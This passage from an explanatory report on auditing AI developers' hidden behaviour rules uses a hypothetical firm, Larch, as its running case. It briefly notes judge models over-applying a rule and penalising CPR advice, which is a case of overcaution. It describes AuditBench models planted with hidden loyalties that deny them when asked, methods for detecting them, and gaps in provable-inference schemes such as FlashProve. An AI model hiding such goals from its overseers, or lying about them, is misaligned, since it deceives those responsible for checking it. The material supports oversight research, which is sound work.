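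The judges sometimes applied the rules too literally. Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and admit that it lacks expertise. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blamed the rule's wording. Larch's reviewer could use a judge model to mark the answers, but people should re-mark a random sample, including answers that the judge passed.

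Chan is cautious about such percentages. A score of 98% may not be meaningfully better than 95%, and a low score may only show that the behaviour is hard to teach. Publishing scores could make specifications worse if developers drop difficult rules or make them vague in response. The certificate should therefore report the number of trials and the kinds of prompt behind each score.

To examine how Larch works, the reviewer could ask who is responsible for making the model follow the specification, how staff turn it into training data, and what prevents unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Chan found no measures against such changes in xAI's August 2025 risk framework, although an unauthorised change had led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments the month before. Staff may not follow a written procedure, so the reviewer should also ask for records of its use.

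### Looking for behaviour outside the rules

Larch's model could have a hidden loyalty that no passage describes. A company that deliberately trained one into its model would be unlikely to publish it, as Chan points out, and would probably leave it out of the reviewer's copy too. The reviewer would then have to find it by studying the model.

Researchers test methods for doing this on models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 such models. Each has one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. The researchers built an AI investigator, gave it different tools and measured how often it succeeded.

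Some tools that did well when the researchers tested them alone did not improve the investigator's results. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training models more strongly not to confess made auditing harder still. A company trying to hide a behaviour would presumably choose the training methods that make auditing hardest.

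Even building a good test is difficult. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models against preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model after allowing for chance. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, which is encouraging, but the screening had already excluded the models whose behaviour was faint or unreliable.

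If Larch's reviewer searches for secret loyalties and finds none, the certificate should list the methods used and not state that the model has none. Access to the hidden rules gives the reviewer some help with the search. After reading passage 407, they know to ask about AI laws, while an outsider would have to guess among a thousand subjects.

### Proving which model answered

The reviewer's results apply only to the model they tested, and Larch could serve a different one the following week. The engineers who examined Huawei's code had a similar problem and tried to solve it by rebuilding the software. Cryptography may eventually offer another solution for AI models.

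Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a prototype, FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. Each reply then comes with a proof, which doesn't reveal the weights, that those weights produced it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that evaluators could use this to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

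The team tested FlashProve on a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 chip processed about 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds. Proving replies used roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

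Larch could reduce the work by proving only the replies that the reviewer picked at random. If it used an uncertified model for 1% of its replies and the reviewer picked 300, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 300 came from the uncertified model. Larch would have to commit to the replies before learning which ones the reviewer had picked.

FlashProve has important gaps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, describes several of them. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that make a chatbot's replies vary, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes. If Larch's model wrote a balanced answer about AI licences and Larch deleted everything after the objections, the proof would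 still be valid.

To make the proofs possible, FlashProve also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. This changed the most likely next token 6.8% of the time in one set of test text and 9.4% of the time in another. Larch would therefore have to serve the provable version of its model, and the reviewer would have to test that version. Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, including the random choices, but its proofs would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits public models better.

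Hidden system prompts also need protection, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that keep both the weights and the prompt secret. If such a system worked at scale, Larch could show that a reply came from the certified prompt without publishing that prompt. The system might also expose interventions like the one Anthropic planned for Fable, since a model or prompt changed for certain users would no longer match the commitment.

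All of these systems are still new. Anthropic described FlashProve as "intermediate progress", and Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. Even a perfect proof would show only which model answered, so the certified model could break passage 212 and its answer would still have a valid proof.

### Step 6: Write the certificate

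After ten weeks, Larch's reviewer might publish this:

> **Certificate for Larch's behaviour specification, version 5**
>
> *Main limits.* Larch may have rules outside the files it disclosed. One hidden passage materially narrows a public promise, though Larch disputes this finding. *Validity.* This certificate was issued on 12 October and expires on 12 January, or earlier if Larch changes any passage or replaces the tested model. *Text.* The reviewer read all 600 passages in a copy from Larch's training system, which matches the root that Larch published on 3 August. *Completeness.* Larch's head of training signed a statement that the company has no other behaviour rules, apart from its prompts for government customers. The reviewer searched the prompts and filters on Larch's public servers and found no others. *Justification.* On first reading, 37 of the 40 redactions had a valid reason.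 Larch has since published two of the other three passages but still withholds passage 407. *Consistency.* Passage 407 narrows the promise of objectivity in passage 88. The reviewer found no other material conflict. *Acceptability.* The reviewer applied Larch's published limits on hidden rules and found that passage 407 breaks the limit on favouring Larch's own interests. *Operation.* The model refused all 3,000 independent requests covered by passage 212. For similar requests in English and Spanish, the violation rate is probably no higher than 0.1% (95% confidence). The reviewer did not test determined attempts to trick the model, and ran too few tests of the other hidden rules to give a useful limit. *Refused access.* Larch withheld its prompts for government customers, citing secrecy, and this certificate does not cover them. It also withheld staff messages about passage 407 without giving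 a reason, and the reviewer counted this second refusal against Larch's claim that the passage is a trade secret. *Disagreement.* Larch's reply appears below. An arbitrator whom both sides chose before the review will decide by 9 November whether Larch must publish passage 407. Larch had no power to edit or veto this certificate.

METR's four criteria for Anthropic's redactions roughly correspond to the justification and consistency entries. Several other terms follow Brundage and colleagues, who want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. The company should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, and an arbitrator should settle any remaining disputes, including those about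 redactions.

If the arbitrator ordered Larch to publish passage 407, anyone could check the wording against the fingerprint from August, so the decision would be easy to enforce in that respect.

A certificate can go out of date before it expires. The reviewer could monitor the fingerprint of Larch's system prompt automatically, but somebody would still have to decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. Cancelling the certificate over every corrected typo would force Larch to renew it constantly, while counting only major changes would give Larch a reason to classify all its changes as minor.

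### Choosing the reviewer

Larch could ask several kinds of reviewer to do this work.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Staff can hold security clearances | Ministers may want to know which orders the model would refuse | Passages about weapons |
| Private auditor | Can assemble specialists and work for months | Larch may pay the bill and choose someone else next time | Leading the review |
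| Court appointee | Larch does not control the appointment, and a judge can enforce access | Usually needs a lawsuit first, and may know little about AI | Disputes over redactions |
| AI model | Can compare thousands of passages quickly | May share the tested model's blind spots, and nobody can hold it to account | Finding possible conflicts for people to check |

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, either commercial or nonprofit, and would have an independent body inspect the auditors' work. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and relies heavily on what the company says. This costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic report among the earliest audits at this level. At the next level, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and interviewing staff, but still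 assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them. This might cost $1 million or more.

Larch's reviewer would work somewhere between these two levels, so the certificate can't rule out a rulebook that Larch has deliberately hidden. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which would require continuous monitoring, surprise inspections and several independent teams, probably with government involvement. The proposal calls this level infeasible at present and estimates that the two upper levels could each cost several million dollars a year.

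A combination of reviewers would probably serve Larch best. A private auditor could lead the review and use an AI model to search for conflicts, preferably one from a developer with no stake in the result. A government specialist could read the weapons passages without seeing the rules on politics. Larch would need a court appointee only if it broke its contract or ended up in litigation, since the arbitrator could handle ordinary disputes.

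Payment is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client, and impose a waiting period before staff move between the audit firm and the company. The proposal also calls for research into other ways of paying. For example, several developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each of them a reviewer paid from it. Larch would still pay for its review, but it could not choose a friendlier reviewer after an unfavourable certificate.
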